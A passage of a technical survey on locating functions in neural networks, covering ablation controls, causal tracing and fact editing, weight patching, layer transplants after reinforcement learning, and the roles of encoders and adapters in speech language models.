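Any sufficiently large lesion will do some harm, so the effect of ablating a set of parts means little without a comparison. The usual remedy is a size-matched random control. If the set S has k members, the researcher draws many random sets of k parts from the rest of the model, ablates each one, and calculates

**specific effect = effect of ablating S − average effect of ablating the random sets**

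Subtracting the average effect of random sets of heads can greatly reduce the effect attributed to a selected set. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, forced open the output gates of a selected set of heads in a model of 1.3 billion parameters, and the prediction loss on one collection of text rose by 2.40 nats. But 30 random sets of the same size raised it by 1.80 nats on average, so only 0.60 nats was specific to the selected heads. Using only 30 random sets also limits certainty, because another set chosen at random would have a 1 in 31 chance of doing more harm than all of them.

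A set can pass this test only because its parts are active on every input. Zhou and colleagues' random control had the same weakness. Jiang and Zhang encountered this problem when they tested whether models could retrieve a fact hidden in a long text. When they silenced the selected parts in two models, retrieval fell from 30 successes in 30 trials to none. Silencing a random set of equal size left all 30 successes intact in both models.

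They then tried a harder control, silencing the most strongly active unselected parts and matching the number of selected parts in each layer. One of the two models still retrieved the fact every time. The other failed every time, as it had when they silenced the selected parts, so in that model the random control had made an ordinary set of strongly active parts look special. Han and colleagues avoided this mistake by comparing each set with equally large sets that mattered for other tasks, so that all the sets contained influential neurons.

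### Two sets of heads with the same effect

Even a well-controlled effect doesn't show that the function could only be in the selected parts. Jiang and Zhang's main experiment uses Mamba-2, a language model without attention. It carries a running state from one token to the next, and a gate in each head sets how strongly the current token changes that state. Some gates open unusually wide at boundaries, such as a line break or the marker that starts a text.

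In the 2.7-billion-parameter version, Jiang and Zhang selected 254 heads whose gates responded strongly to the opening marker and not to the other kinds of token they tested (set A). They also selected the 254 heads that ranked highest by activation (set B). The two sets shared 13 heads, which is about the overlap expected by chance, since each set contains about 5% of the model's heads.

They silenced the output of each set and measured the rise in prediction loss, in nats above the average for random sets, on the first eight tokens of a text and on line breaks:

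| Heads silenced | Start of a text | Line breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Set A | 1.70 | 6.79 |
| Set B | 2.40 | 7.34 |
| Set A without the 13 shared heads | 0.82 | 6.58 |
| Set B without the 13 shared heads | −0.16 | 1.68 |

A researcher who used only one of the two methods would have found 254 heads with a large, specific effect and could easily have reported them as the circuit. Another researcher using the other method would have reported a different circuit.

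The last two rows weaken the evidence for two separate working locations. At the start of a text, the remainder of set B, the 241 heads left after excluding the 13 shared ones, has no specific effect, so the apparent second location is really just the shared heads. Both remainders still matter only for line breaks. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, only the remainder of set B mattered, on both measures. The evidence for two separate locations therefore rests on one case in four. That is enough to refute the assumption that a strong effect identifies a unique set, but it gives little indication of how often the assumption fails.

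Sets A and B, which have the same effect when silenced, may also both be parts of one larger mechanism rather than alternatives to each other. If either could do the job alone, silencing the other would do no harm. The phone, for example, fails completely if it loses either its encoder or its adapter, because recognition needs both.

Another result counts against inferring the heads' function from the signal used to find them. When Jiang and Zhang removed the input-dependent part of the gate signal in set A, the loss changed by at most 0.16 nats. Silencing the output of the same heads raised the loss by 1.7 nats at the start of a text and by 7.3 nats on line breaks. The gates' response to the opening marker was a good way to find important heads, even though it isn't what makes them important.

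### Heads or directions

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) allows a comparison between localising a function to attention heads and localising it to directions. The researchers tried to make 11 models produce the halting speech of Broca's aphasia or the fluent but empty speech of Wernicke's. They trained a classifier on transcripts of patients' speech, then silenced heads until the classifier labelled the model's retelling of Cinderella or its instructions for making a sandwich as the intended type. Finally, they restored every head they could without losing the effect.

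The remaining heads looked like a tight circuit, since each one was necessary. However, the two types of lesion shared three times as many heads as chance would predict, and only one of 184 answers to new prompts showed the intended type of aphasia. The models' language was still impaired on these prompts, but with no specific pattern.

Adding directions worked better than lesioning. To get each direction, the researchers subtracted the average activation on healthy speakers' transcripts from the average on patients' transcripts. They then added it to the stream of an intact model at one layer. On new prompts, the classifier found the intended type in 67 of 153 answers, compared with 1 of 139 for lesions in the same models. This fits the two-neuron example, in which a direction isolates what no single unit can.

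The comparison was not quite fair to the heads, because the search for them was fitted to a single answer, whereas each direction was an average over dozens or hundreds of transcripts. A search over many prompts might find heads that generalise. The directions also overlap. The cosine c between the Broca and Wernicke directions was typically 0.79 to 0.90, so by 1 − c², removing one would leave only about 19 to 38% of the other.

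Experiments that remove directions need random controls as much as experiments that ablate heads do. Removing a lesion's own direction from the residual stream stopped the aphasic speech in 53 of 54 cases, but removing a random direction stopped it in 50 or 51. In nearly all cases the model went from aphasic speech to gibberish rather than recovering.

### Selective effect, unique place, complete mechanism

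"The model does X here" can mean any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence. The weakest is that changing this part of the model affects X more than it affects other tasks. Han and colleagues' results support that claim for language, formal reasoning and physical reasoning, for the few highest-ranked neurons. The claim can be true even when representations are distributed, because a part can contribute more to one task than to others while thousands of other parts contribute too.

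The claim that X happens here and nowhere else is much harder to defend, and none of these studies establishes it. Nobody can test every set of 254 heads. Jiang and Zhang suggest selecting parts again by a different method and ablating the parts unique to each set, which takes little compute. The claim passes this one test if ablating the parts unique to the second set has no effect, and fails if ablating the unique parts has an effect for both sets.

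Showing that a mechanism is complete also requires a test of sufficiency. Hanna and colleagues' circuits come closest to passing one, since each recovers at least 85% of the model's performance when the rest of the model runs on the wrong prompt. But a complete circuit may not be the only one, because a model with two interchangeable heads could have a fully faithful circuit with either head. A list of the connections a model needs to choose between "is" and "are" also doesn't explain how it makes the choice.

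## Does finding where a function sits show where to change it?

Suppose Austria moves its capital to Salzburg, and an engineer wants to correct the phone without retraining it. If she has found the layer that holds the fact, she will naturally edit that layer. The edit also tests her finding, because if the layer does hold the fact, editing it should work better than making the same kind of edit elsewhere.

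### Tracing one fact through a model

The best-known method for finding facts is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It is a form of activation patching that damages a run and then repairs one piece of it. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle", it takes three runs:

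1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save its activations at every layer and every token.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, so "Seattle" becomes improbable.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one saved activation, at one layer and one token. The rest of the computation continues from there.

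The effect of the restored activation is

**indirect effect = P(Seattle) in the restored run − P(Seattle) in the corrupted run**

If the noise lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1 and restoring one activation raises it to 0.5, the indirect effect is 0.4, half of the drop caused by the noise.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. They concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name.

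To test this, they built an editing method called ROME. It treats a weight matrix W in one feed-forward block as a memory in which a key vector k, representing the subject, retrieves a value vector v, so that Wk = v. To change where the model locates the Space Needle, ROME searches for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris". It then adjusts W so that k retrieves v*, while changing other stored pairs as little as possible. On one standard set of facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

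### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

ROME's success seemed to confirm the tracing results, but Meng and colleagues had compared the two only as averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared them fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly. For many of these facts, tracing pointed to layers well outside the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit.

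They edited every fact at nine different layers and measured success as a share of the possible improvement:

**rewrite score = (new probability of the false answer − old probability) / (1 − old probability)**

Facts with a stronger tracing effect at a layer were generally no easier to rewrite there. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

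These figures may partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there were few failures for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found the same result when they measured whether an edit carried over to paraphrases and left similar facts unchanged. The result also held for GPT-2 XL and for a second set of facts.

They then tried to bring the two procedures closer together. The table shows the five editing problems they used, with the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in":

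| Problem | Subject in the prompt | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Intact | Make "Sweden" more probable |
| Tracing reversal | Intact | Produce the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy |
| Fact erasure | Intact | Make "Spain" less probable |
| Fact amplification | Intact | Make "Spain" more probable |
| Fact forcing | Noisy | Make "Spain" more probable |

Across these problems and four editing methods, tracing explained at most 3.2% of the variance beyond what the choice of layer explained. The relation was strongest for fact forcing with fine-tuning (ordinary training restricted to one or five layers). Fact forcing resembles tracing most closely, because both push a noisy prompt towards the true answer, but it has little practical use. Even for this problem, an engineer would do better to ignore the trace and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

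### Wrong location or wrong test

One explanation is that tracing doesn't find where a model keeps a fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that the location it finds can shift with the prompt's wording. Tracing put the Eiffel Tower's city at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for a third phrasing. The weights are the same each time, so at least some of the variation must come from how the model uses the fact. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes parts that look up a fact from parts that extract it for the answer. Methods that trace effects on the output can select both, and edits based on these methods may fail when someone prompts for the fact in another way.

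Noise is unlikely to be the whole problem, though, because other methods identify the same layers. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) compared causal tracing with a gradient-based method and with zeroing groups of feed-forward blocks. They tested LLaDA and Dream, two models that write by filling in blanked-out words. Across layers, results from the other two methods had rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 with tracing. In LLaDA, tracing effects also had a correlation of 0.98 with editing success across layers, but in Dream the two patterns diverged after the early-to-middle layers. These results are averages over facts, so even LLaDA's high correlation is compatible with what Hase and colleagues found for individual facts.

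Hase and colleagues favour a different explanation, that whether a layer carries a fact is separate from whether it is a good place to edit that fact. Every layer adds to the same stream, so one layer can override another. Suppose three layers in the phone add 3, 2 and 1 to the score of "Vienna". If an edit makes any one of them add 10 to the score of "Salzburg", the answer changes, even if that layer had contributed least. ROME searches for a value that produces the new answer, so it can succeed at any layer whose output the later layers can still use. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so.

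If they are right, a successful edit is also weak evidence that someone has found the right place. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, showed this for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. They selected the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed direction to these heads' outputs improved the model's answers more than doing the same to 16 random heads. But when Wang and Veitch optimised the edit for each set, the random heads often did just as well, and both sets came close to the result of training all the heads. Editing a single head also matched that result for five of 24 heads chosen at random. The selected heads had seemed better in the first comparison because the simple edit suited them better.

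### Overwriting a fact and erasing it

Location may matter more for removing a fact than for overriding it. In the fact-erasure problem, an edit counts as successful if it makes the answer "Spain" improbable, which it can do by suppressing the answer while leaving the fact in the weights.

To tell the two apart, researchers need a model in which they know where the facts are. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) made such models by training them on the personal details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and let the text about each group change only its own randomly scattered 5% of the eligible weights. Ordinary text could change all the weights. They then used several "unlearning" methods to remove information about three of the groups and checked which weights each method changed.

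The precision score is the probability that a weight holding the targeted details showed more sign of editing than a weight elsewhere, so guessing gives 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, although it suppressed the addresses nearly as well as a simple method that could change only the weights holding them. That restricted method scored 0.915, which is high by design.

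After deleting personal details from the models, Boglioni and colleagues briefly trained the models on other people's details and tried to extract the deleted ones. The model edited in the right place leaked the fewest email addresses, but the best existing method protected phone numbers and driving licences equally well. Knowing the location can therefore make erasure more durable, at least in a model whose builders confined each fact to known weights. Ordinary training doesn't confine facts in this way, so an ordinary model may have no comparably precise location to find.

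### Parts that supply a skill and parts that route it

An activation includes what earlier layers contributed, so a part can look important under activation patching because of what it receives from them. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, therefore copied weights instead of activations. They gave the same prompt to a base model and a version of it trained to follow instructions, then replaced the weights of one head or neuron in the base model with the trained version's weights.

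They used instructions such as writing only in capital letters or avoiding commas. To see whether a transplant had worked, they found the direction in the trained model's activations that separates prompts with the instruction from prompts without it. If F is the similarity between a model's internal state and that direction,

**recovery = (F with the part replaced − F in the base model) / (F in the trained model − F in the base model)**

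For the capital-letters task in Llama-3.2-3B, copying activations identified mainly heads in the middle layers, while copying weights identified mainly neurons in the early layers. When Sun and colleagues ablated a few of the middle heads, performance fell sharply, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of the skill. Ablating the early neurons also did considerable damage, and restoring them recovered much more.

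A head can be necessary and yet restore little if its job is to move a signal that other parts produce. As a simple model, let performance be the strength of the signal multiplied by the quality of its delivery:

| System | Signal | Delivery | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trained model, head ablated | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Base model | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Base model with the trained head | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
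| Base model with the trained neurons | 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

Ablating the head ruins performance because nothing else delivers the signal, but restoring it hardly helps because the base model can already deliver the signal well and has almost none to deliver. In the phone, a head that carries the country's name to the end of the question would behave the same way if the encoder failed to recognise the country.

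Sun and colleagues support this account by tracing which neurons feed the important heads. Across six tasks, these neurons overlapped by 0.35 on average with those that weight patching had picked out. But weight patching can detect only differences between the two models, so patching a head that training left unchanged would recover nothing, however essential the head was. The method also copied all of a neuron's weights but only part of each head's, because in many models several heads share the rest. This difference may explain some of the contrast between heads and neurons.

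Here, finding the location helped to change the model. Transplanting the 5% of heads and neurons that weight patching ranked highest gave the base model much of the instruction-following ability it lacked, and more than transplanting the top 5% from activation patching did. Weight patching has an advantage over causal tracing for this purpose because it ranks parts by what happens when their weights change.

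### Transplanting layers in vision-language models

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, first located functions in models that answer questions about images, then tested whether training gains moved with the layers. Developers often train these models on worked examples and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

To locate vision, they made pairs of images that differed in one respect, such as the number of objects. They replaced one image's activations at one layer with the other's and checked whether the answer changed. Recognising objects depended mostly on early layers, while reading text and counting depended mostly on early and middle layers. To locate reasoning, they skipped one layer at a time by setting its weights to zero, so that its input passed through unchanged. Skipping late layers did the most harm to answers on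 written mathematics problems.

The second result doesn't show that late layers do the reasoning. They may turn any finished result into words, so skipping one would spoil the answer even if the reasoning was sound. Li and colleagues also limited answers to 128 tokens, which is short for a worked solution, so a skip that only made the answer longer could count as an error. They acknowledge that skipping a layer shows that it is necessary, not that it is sufficient or solely responsible. Skipping the same layers while the model copies a sentence or names a colour would show how much of the harm is not specific to reasoning.

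They then copied layers from models trained with reinforcement learning into the versions from before that training. The table shows the change in score in points for three families of models. "Written" means text-only mathematics, and "image" means mathematics problems that the model solves both from the picture and from a description of it.

| Model family | Test | All layers | Middle and late layers | Early layers |
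|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMReasoner | Written | 0 | +3 | −5 |
| | Image | +6 | +4 | +2 |
| MMR1 | Written | +2 | +1 | +19 |
| | Image | +8 | +5 | +10 |
| ReVisual-R1 | Written | +7 | +4 | +4 |
| | Image | +3 | +3 | 0 |

The middle and late layers carry over much of the gain on image problems, and they are the only combination that improves both scores in all three families. But the gains are small, and on written problems OpenMMReasoner had no overall gain to transfer. In MMR1, the early layers alone did far better on written problems than all the layers from reinforcement learning together, which is hard to explain if the improvement lies in the later layers.

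Li and colleagues also repeated the reinforcement learning with one third of the layers frozen, and concluded that the gains depend on changing the late layers. Their results don't support this for reasoning. The score on written problems rose from 26 to 34 whether or not the late layers were frozen. On image problems, the score rose by 8 points with ordinary reinforcement learning and by 6 with the late layers frozen. Even if the model reasons in its late layers, training can improve its reasoning by changing other layers.

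The best part to change may even be one that hinders the task. In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) searched for up to three attention heads whose removal would improve a model. Zeroing the chosen heads raised the accuracy of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, from 70.4% to 83.5% on new arithmetic problems. They also proved that training can produce such heads in a small attention model that learns two tasks with conflicting demands on the same input. One head comes to hold the feature that only the second task needs, so removing that head improves performance on the first task and harms it on the second.

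## What do the encoder, the adapter and the language model do in a speech system?

A cascade is the easiest kind of speech system to analyse module by module, because only text passes from the recogniser to the language model. An engineer can read the transcript, correct it and run the language model again. A correct transcript is also a better substitute than most of those in earlier sections, because the language model learned from ordinary text.

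If a cascade answers 80% of spoken questions correctly, and 88% when an engineer replaces every recognised transcript with a perfect one, then recognition errors lower its accuracy by 8 points. The remaining 12 points of error can't all be attributed to the language model, because some questions may depend on a tone of voice that even a perfect transcript leaves out.

The 8-point loss also depends on which language model receives the transcripts. A model that can interpret "Ostria" as Austria might score 86% with the same recognised text and 88% with perfect text, a loss of 2 points. A model that often gets capitals wrong might score 48% with the recognised text and 52% with perfect text, a loss of 4 points, because it would have answered many of the misrecognised questions incorrectly even with perfect text.

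Hacioglu, Manjunath and Stolcke (2025), in *SpeechLLMs for Large-scale Contextualized Zero-shot Slot Filling*, made this replacement in a system that extracts labelled details, such as dates, from call-centre conversations. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of extracted details that are correct with the share of all correct details that the system finds. The language model scored 0.916 with correct transcripts and 0.787 with a recogniser's transcripts, a loss of 0.129. On calls from another source, the loss was 0.247 for labels that had occurred in training and 0.154 for new ones, although the recogniser and the recording conditions were the same. The language model scored only 0.663 for new labels even with correct transcripts, which left less room for the score to fall.

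### Crossing recognisers with language models

A more thorough test combines every recogniser with every language model. *The Effectiveness of Speech Modality Integration into LLMs* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) does this for speech translation, with four recognisers and three language models. Two of its measures show opposite patterns. One is the gender gap on sentences whose wording shows whether a person is a man or a woman. This gap is the score for men minus the score for women, as a percentage of the score for men. The other measure is the estimated quality of translations of noisy YouTube clips.

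| Recogniser | Gap: Aya | Gap: Gemma 3 | Gap: Tower+ | Quality: Aya | Quality: Gemma 3 | Quality: Tower+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 17.8 | 26.1 | −3.9 | 66.2 | 64.9 | 63.9 |
| Seamless | 19.0 | 26.5 | −3.1 | 36.6 | 36.0 | 36.2 |
| Canary | 17.7 | 25.7 | −4.0 | 66.1 | 64.9 | 63.9 |
| OWSM | 18.9 | 25.2 | −4.2 | 53.7 | 52.4 | 52.3 |

Changing the recogniser moves the gender gap by at most 1.3 points, while changing the language model moves it by about 30. On the YouTube clips, changing the recogniser moves quality by up to 30 points, and changing the language model moves it by at most 2.3. This is good evidence that the gender gap comes from the language models. That makes sense, because the clues to gender are in the words, and any recogniser that gets the words right passes them on. A recogniser that often confused "he" with "she" would presumably change the gap too.

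Researchers can't freely swap the parts of a speech language model, because its adapter is specific to one encoder and one language model.

### What an adapter has to do

The system in *FBK's Long-form SpeechLLMs for IWSLT 2026 Instruction Following* (2026) shortens the encoder's output and converts it to the language model's format in two steps. The encoder produces 50 vectors of 1,024 numbers per second. A convolution combines them eight at a time, leaving 6.25 per second, so a ten-second question shrinks from 500 vectors to about 63. A linear layer then turns each vector into the 2,560 numbers that the language model accepts.

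Adapters come in three main types:

- A *linear or multilayer projection* multiplies each vector by a matrix, or by several with a nonlinear step in between. To shorten the sequence, it can first join neighbouring vectors end to end.
- A *convolution* slides along the sequence and computes one new vector from each group of neighbours. A projection normally follows.
- A *query-based adapter* has a set of learned vectors, the queries, which gather information from the encoder's output by attention. The number of queries fixes the number of output vectors, however many go in.

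The types overlap. If a convolution takes eight vectors at a time, without overlap or a nonlinear step, its output is

**W₁h₁ + W₂h₂ + … + W₈h₈ = [W₁ W₂ … W₈] × [h₁; h₂; …; h₈]**

The right-hand side is a linear projection of eight joined vectors. An adapter's type therefore says little about what it has learned to do.

An adapter can lose information when it shortens the sequence of vectors. *Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* (Deng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a system failed to transcribe names, medical terms and other key items in full. The error rate was 10.1% with a linear adapter that kept every vector, and 15.7% with each of two adapters that shortened the sequence to bring it closer to the text's length.

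### Matching adapter outputs to words

The adapter's output vectors have the same size as the vectors that represent written tokens, so researchers can ask which token each one most resembles. Ògúnrèmí, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate*, did this for three models, using 1,000 recordings in each of 12 languages. If q is an adapter output, Eᵢ the vector for token i, and m the average of all the token vectors, the nearest token is the one that maximises

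**cos(q − m, Eᵢ − m)**

They then compared each spoken word with the tokens nearest to it. They counted the word as transcribed if one of the tokens matched it exactly. If none did, they looked for a translation, then for a word of similar meaning, and finally for a transliteration, in which the tokens contain about half of the word's sounds in the right order.

SALMONN's query-based adapter produces one vector for every 340 milliseconds of speech. More than 90% of the tokens nearest to these vectors were English, whatever the speaker's language, and they often translated the spoken word or had a related meaning. Qwen2-Audio uses a multilayer projection that produces one vector per 40 milliseconds. Its nearest tokens also included translations, but many Chinese tokens appeared among the English ones, and transcriptions of the spoken word were more common than in SALMONN. Phi-4-Multimodal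 also uses a multilayer projection, with one vector per 80 milliseconds. Over 90% of its nearest tokens were English, but they mostly resembled the sound of the spoken word. For the French word "mari" (husband), they included "aris" and "ari".

Ògúnrèmí and colleagues suggest that the encoders explain the difference. SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio use versions of Whisper, which learned both to transcribe speech and to translate it into English, whereas Phi-4-Multimodal's encoder learned only to transcribe. This explanation is plausible, but the three models differ in many other ways. The amount of audio each vector covers also matters. For a word that lasts 0.4 seconds, Qwen2-Audio produces about ten vectors and SALMONN produces one or two, so Qwen2-Audio has more chances of an exact match. At best, the method could account for half of the words in a transcript.

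They also trained probes on the encoders' and the adapters' outputs. The last column below shows how well the similarity of two sentences' vectors correlates with people's judgements of how similar the sentences are in meaning.

| Model | Speech sounds identified, encoder → adapter | Words identified, encoder → adapter | Correlation with judged meaning, encoder → adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN | 84.3% → 69.7% | 52.9% → 38.8% | 0.47 → 0.63 |
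| Qwen2-Audio | 84.3% → 74.2% | 78.3% → 69.7% | 0.09 → 0.13 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 30.8% → 32.4% | 12.3% → 32.3% | 0.21 → 0.54 |

Phi-4-Multimodal's adapter can't add information about the recording that the encoder's output lacks, so the rise from 12.3% to 32.3% must mean that the adapter makes words easier for a simple probe to read. It seems to be doing part of the speech recognition, which the adapters after the two Whisper encoders have less need to do.

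### Why a nearest token is not evidence of use

Every vector has a nearest token, even a vector of random noise, and the match can be poor. If the cosine between an adapter output and its nearest token is 0.3, then 1 − 0.3², or 91%, of the output's squared length lies in other directions, and the language model receives that part too. An output whose nearest token is "Sunday" could carry the speaker's mood, the position of a pause or the word "Tuesday" in those directions.

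An adapter that can pass on only vocabulary vectors may still use them in unexpected ways. In *Is Text All You Need?*, Hsu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built an adapter whose outputs are each a weighted average of 16 token vectors, chosen from about 152,000. They trained it and parts of the language model on transcription, emotion recognition and spoken reasoning, without specifying which tokens to choose. The system got 4.0% of words wrong on clear recordings and named the speaker's emotion correctly 84.3% of the time.

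A probe could predict the emotion from the choice of tokens alone, at least as accurately as from the encoder's averaged output. The tokens therefore encoded the tone of voice as well as a transcript. Interventions showed that the language model's output depended on the order of the vectors and on the learned match between the tokens selected and the vectors passed on. Making the 16 weights exactly equal had a much smaller effect.

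A similar intervention would make the nearest-token results more informative. Researchers could replace each adapter output in SALMONN with the vector of its nearest token. If the model still answered correctly, the tokens would be sufficient for the task. If it failed, either the task would depend on information in the rest of each vector, or the language model would need the kind of vectors the adapter normally supplies.

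### Exchanging the encoder

Mizumoto and Fujita (2026), in *Does Translation-Enhanced Speech Encoder Pre-training Affect Speech LLMs?*, varied the very factor that Ògúnrèmí and colleagues suspected. They trained three encoders of the same design on about 130,000 hours of English, Japanese, Chinese and German speech. One learned only to transcribe. Another also learned to translate the other three languages into English, and the third learned to translate in both directions. They connected each encoder to the same frozen language model and trained a new adapter for each, with two convolutional layers and a projection. These are the results with a 3-billion-parameter language model:

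| Encoder's training | Japanese characters wrong | English commands understood | German commands understood | English emotions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription only | 22.4% | 57.3% | 57.9% | 49.2% |
| With translation into English | 16.6% | 58.5% | 62.1% | 50.3% |
| With translation in both directions | 15.8% | 64.5% | 66.3% | 49.5% |

Understanding of English commands hardly improved until the encoder was trained to translate *from* English, which is hard to explain unless the training task matters.

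Mizumoto and Fujita go further, and say that any difference in performance comes solely from the quality of the encoder's representations. Write S(E, A, L) for the score of a system with encoder E, adapter A and language model L. If A₁ is the adapter trained for encoder E₁, and A₂ the one trained for E₂, what they measured is

**S(E₂, A₂, L) − S(E₁, A₁, L)**

The two systems differ in both the encoder and the adapter. The encoder's training is the cause, because it was the only deliberate change, but part of its effect may come through the adapter. The translating encoder may extract more of the meaning, or both encoders may extract the same amount, with one presenting it in a format that a small adapter can convert more easily. As with the jointly trained phone, keeping A₁ and exchanging only the encoder wouldn't show which is true. Repeating the comparison with a much larger adapter would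 be more useful. If the gap closed, the format would be the likelier explanation.

When they trained the encoder along with the adapter, the advantage of two-way translation over transcription alone for translation into English fell only from 3.3 to 2.8 points on BLEU, a measure of translation quality. An encoder that needed only to change its format might have caught up more, although this training used far less speech than the original training.

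Error rates can also depend heavily on the other modules. With the transcription-only encoder, the error rate for German was 27.1% with a 1-billion-parameter language model and 42.5% with the larger one. The encoder was identical, so either the larger model suited it less well or the training of one adapter went badly. Each score is an average of three test runs, but the training was not repeated.

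### When a better adapter raises the score

Engineers often infer an adapter's function by replacing it with a simpler one and measuring the effect. In *Ti-Audio* (2026), a speech system for Tibetan, replacing the adapter with a single matrix raised the word error rate from 14.5% to 27.5%. The paper presents this as evidence that the adapter is crucial for aligning acoustic detail with meaning. Like other tests that involve retraining, the comparison shows which design learns the task better, but it doesn't show what function the original adapter performs.

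Hacioglu and colleagues compared several adapters on the call-centre task, all with the same eightfold shortening. They first trained only the adapter, then trained it together with a small set of added weights in the language model:

| Adapter | Parameters (millions) | F1, language model frozen | F1, language model also trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 3.4 | 0.402 | 0.665 |
| Linear | 8.4 | 0.658 | 0.707 |
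| Multilayer | 21.0 | 0.697 | 0.768 |
| Transformer | 67.2 | 0.742 | 0.550 |
| Larger convolution | 68.2 | 0.699 | not reported |

Size explains much of the difference in the left-hand scores, since the larger convolution does far better than the small one, so these scores don't show that an adapter needs attention over the whole recording. The order also changes when the language model can learn. The transformer's training became unstable, and a slower start raised its score to 0.748, still below the multilayer projection's 0.768. That difference is too small to mean much, because scores varied by about 2 points between runs and saved versions. The small convolution trailed the transformer by 0.34 with a frozen language model, but by only 0.08 when the language model could learn too.

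Converting speech into a format the language model can read may not be the main thing these adapters learned. Given correct transcripts, the untrained language model scored only 0.082, because it found most of the right details but also listed many wrong ones. With the transformer adapter, the same frozen model scored 0.742 from speech. More accurate speech recognition can't explain this improvement, since the transcripts were already correct. The adapter must also have steered the model towards the kind of answer the task required, as a good prompt would, and a larger adapter may simply be better at steering. To compare how well the adapters convey speech, one could first train the language model on correct transcripts, then freeze it and train the adapters.

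### When the recording and the transcript disagree

Conflicting inputs offer a way to study the language model's part. Billa (2026), in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, gave models a recording together with a transcript in which one detail was wrong. For example, the speaker says "his three daughters", the transcript has "his two daughters", and the model has to choose between "three" and "two". The prompt warns that the transcript may contain errors and asks for an answer based on the audio. The measure is

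**text dominance ratio = answers that follow the transcript / (answers that follow the transcript + answers that follow the recording)**

A ratio of 0% means that the model always follows the recording. Across 57,602 items in eight languages, the ratio was 16.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 23.2% for GPT-4o, 48.8% for Ultravox and 63.2% for Qwen2-Audio. Failure to understand the recordings can't fully explain these ratios, since Gemini answered 97.2% of the questions correctly from the recording alone.

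Billa then trained two versions of Ultravox, updating only the adapter in one and only low-rank weights in the language model in the other. With low-rank weights, each selected weight matrix W becomes W + BA, where B and A are narrow matrices with few numbers to learn. Half the training items were conflicts about numbers or adjectives, and the other half had correct transcripts. The tests used conflicts about times and negations, which hadn't occurred in training.

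| Version of Ultravox | Text dominance ratio | Accuracy, recording only | Accuracy, recording and correct transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4% | 80.1% | 85.3% |
| Adapter trained | 75.9% | 53.8% | 84.5% |
| Language model trained | 25.5% | 56.3% | 86.2% |

The middle column casts doubt on Billa's conclusion that the outcome of a conflict depends more on how the language model weights its sources than on the adapter. With two options, guessing gives 50% accuracy. If a model uses the recording on a share h of the questions and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is h + (1 − h)/2, so h is twice the accuracy minus 1. By this formula, h is 0.60 for the original Ultravox, 0.08 after adapter training and 0.13 after language-model training.

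A model that can hardly use the recording will tend to follow the transcript, however it weighs the two. The rise to 75.9% could therefore come entirely from damage to the audio input. Billa similarly suggests that the adapter's vectors drifted away from those the frozen language model could use. But the adapter clearly affects the outcome, since its output can change the ratio by 26 points.

The fall to 25.5% is harder to explain, because the model gets little from the recording alone yet chooses the answer that matches it in about three conflicts out of four. It may have learned to contradict the transcript. In the tests, only the conflict prompts included the warning about errors. If the training prompts followed the same pattern, the model could have answered correctly without using the recording, by choosing the option that the transcript doesn't support when there was a warning and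 the option that it does support when there wasn't. This rule would produce a low ratio, high accuracy with correct transcripts, and guessing when there is no transcript, much as the table shows.

Alternatively, the model may still recognize speech well and merely handle a recording without a transcript badly, because training never included one. The results by language don't settle this. After language-model training, the ratio was 8 to 14% in the five European languages but 49 to 54% in Arabic, Japanese and Chinese. Simply contradicting the transcript should work in Chinese too, if the model reads Chinese well enough, but a ratio near 50% may just mean that it was answering at random. Pairing *correct* transcripts with the warning would be a better test, because a model that uses the recording would still answer correctly, while one that contradicts the transcript would not.

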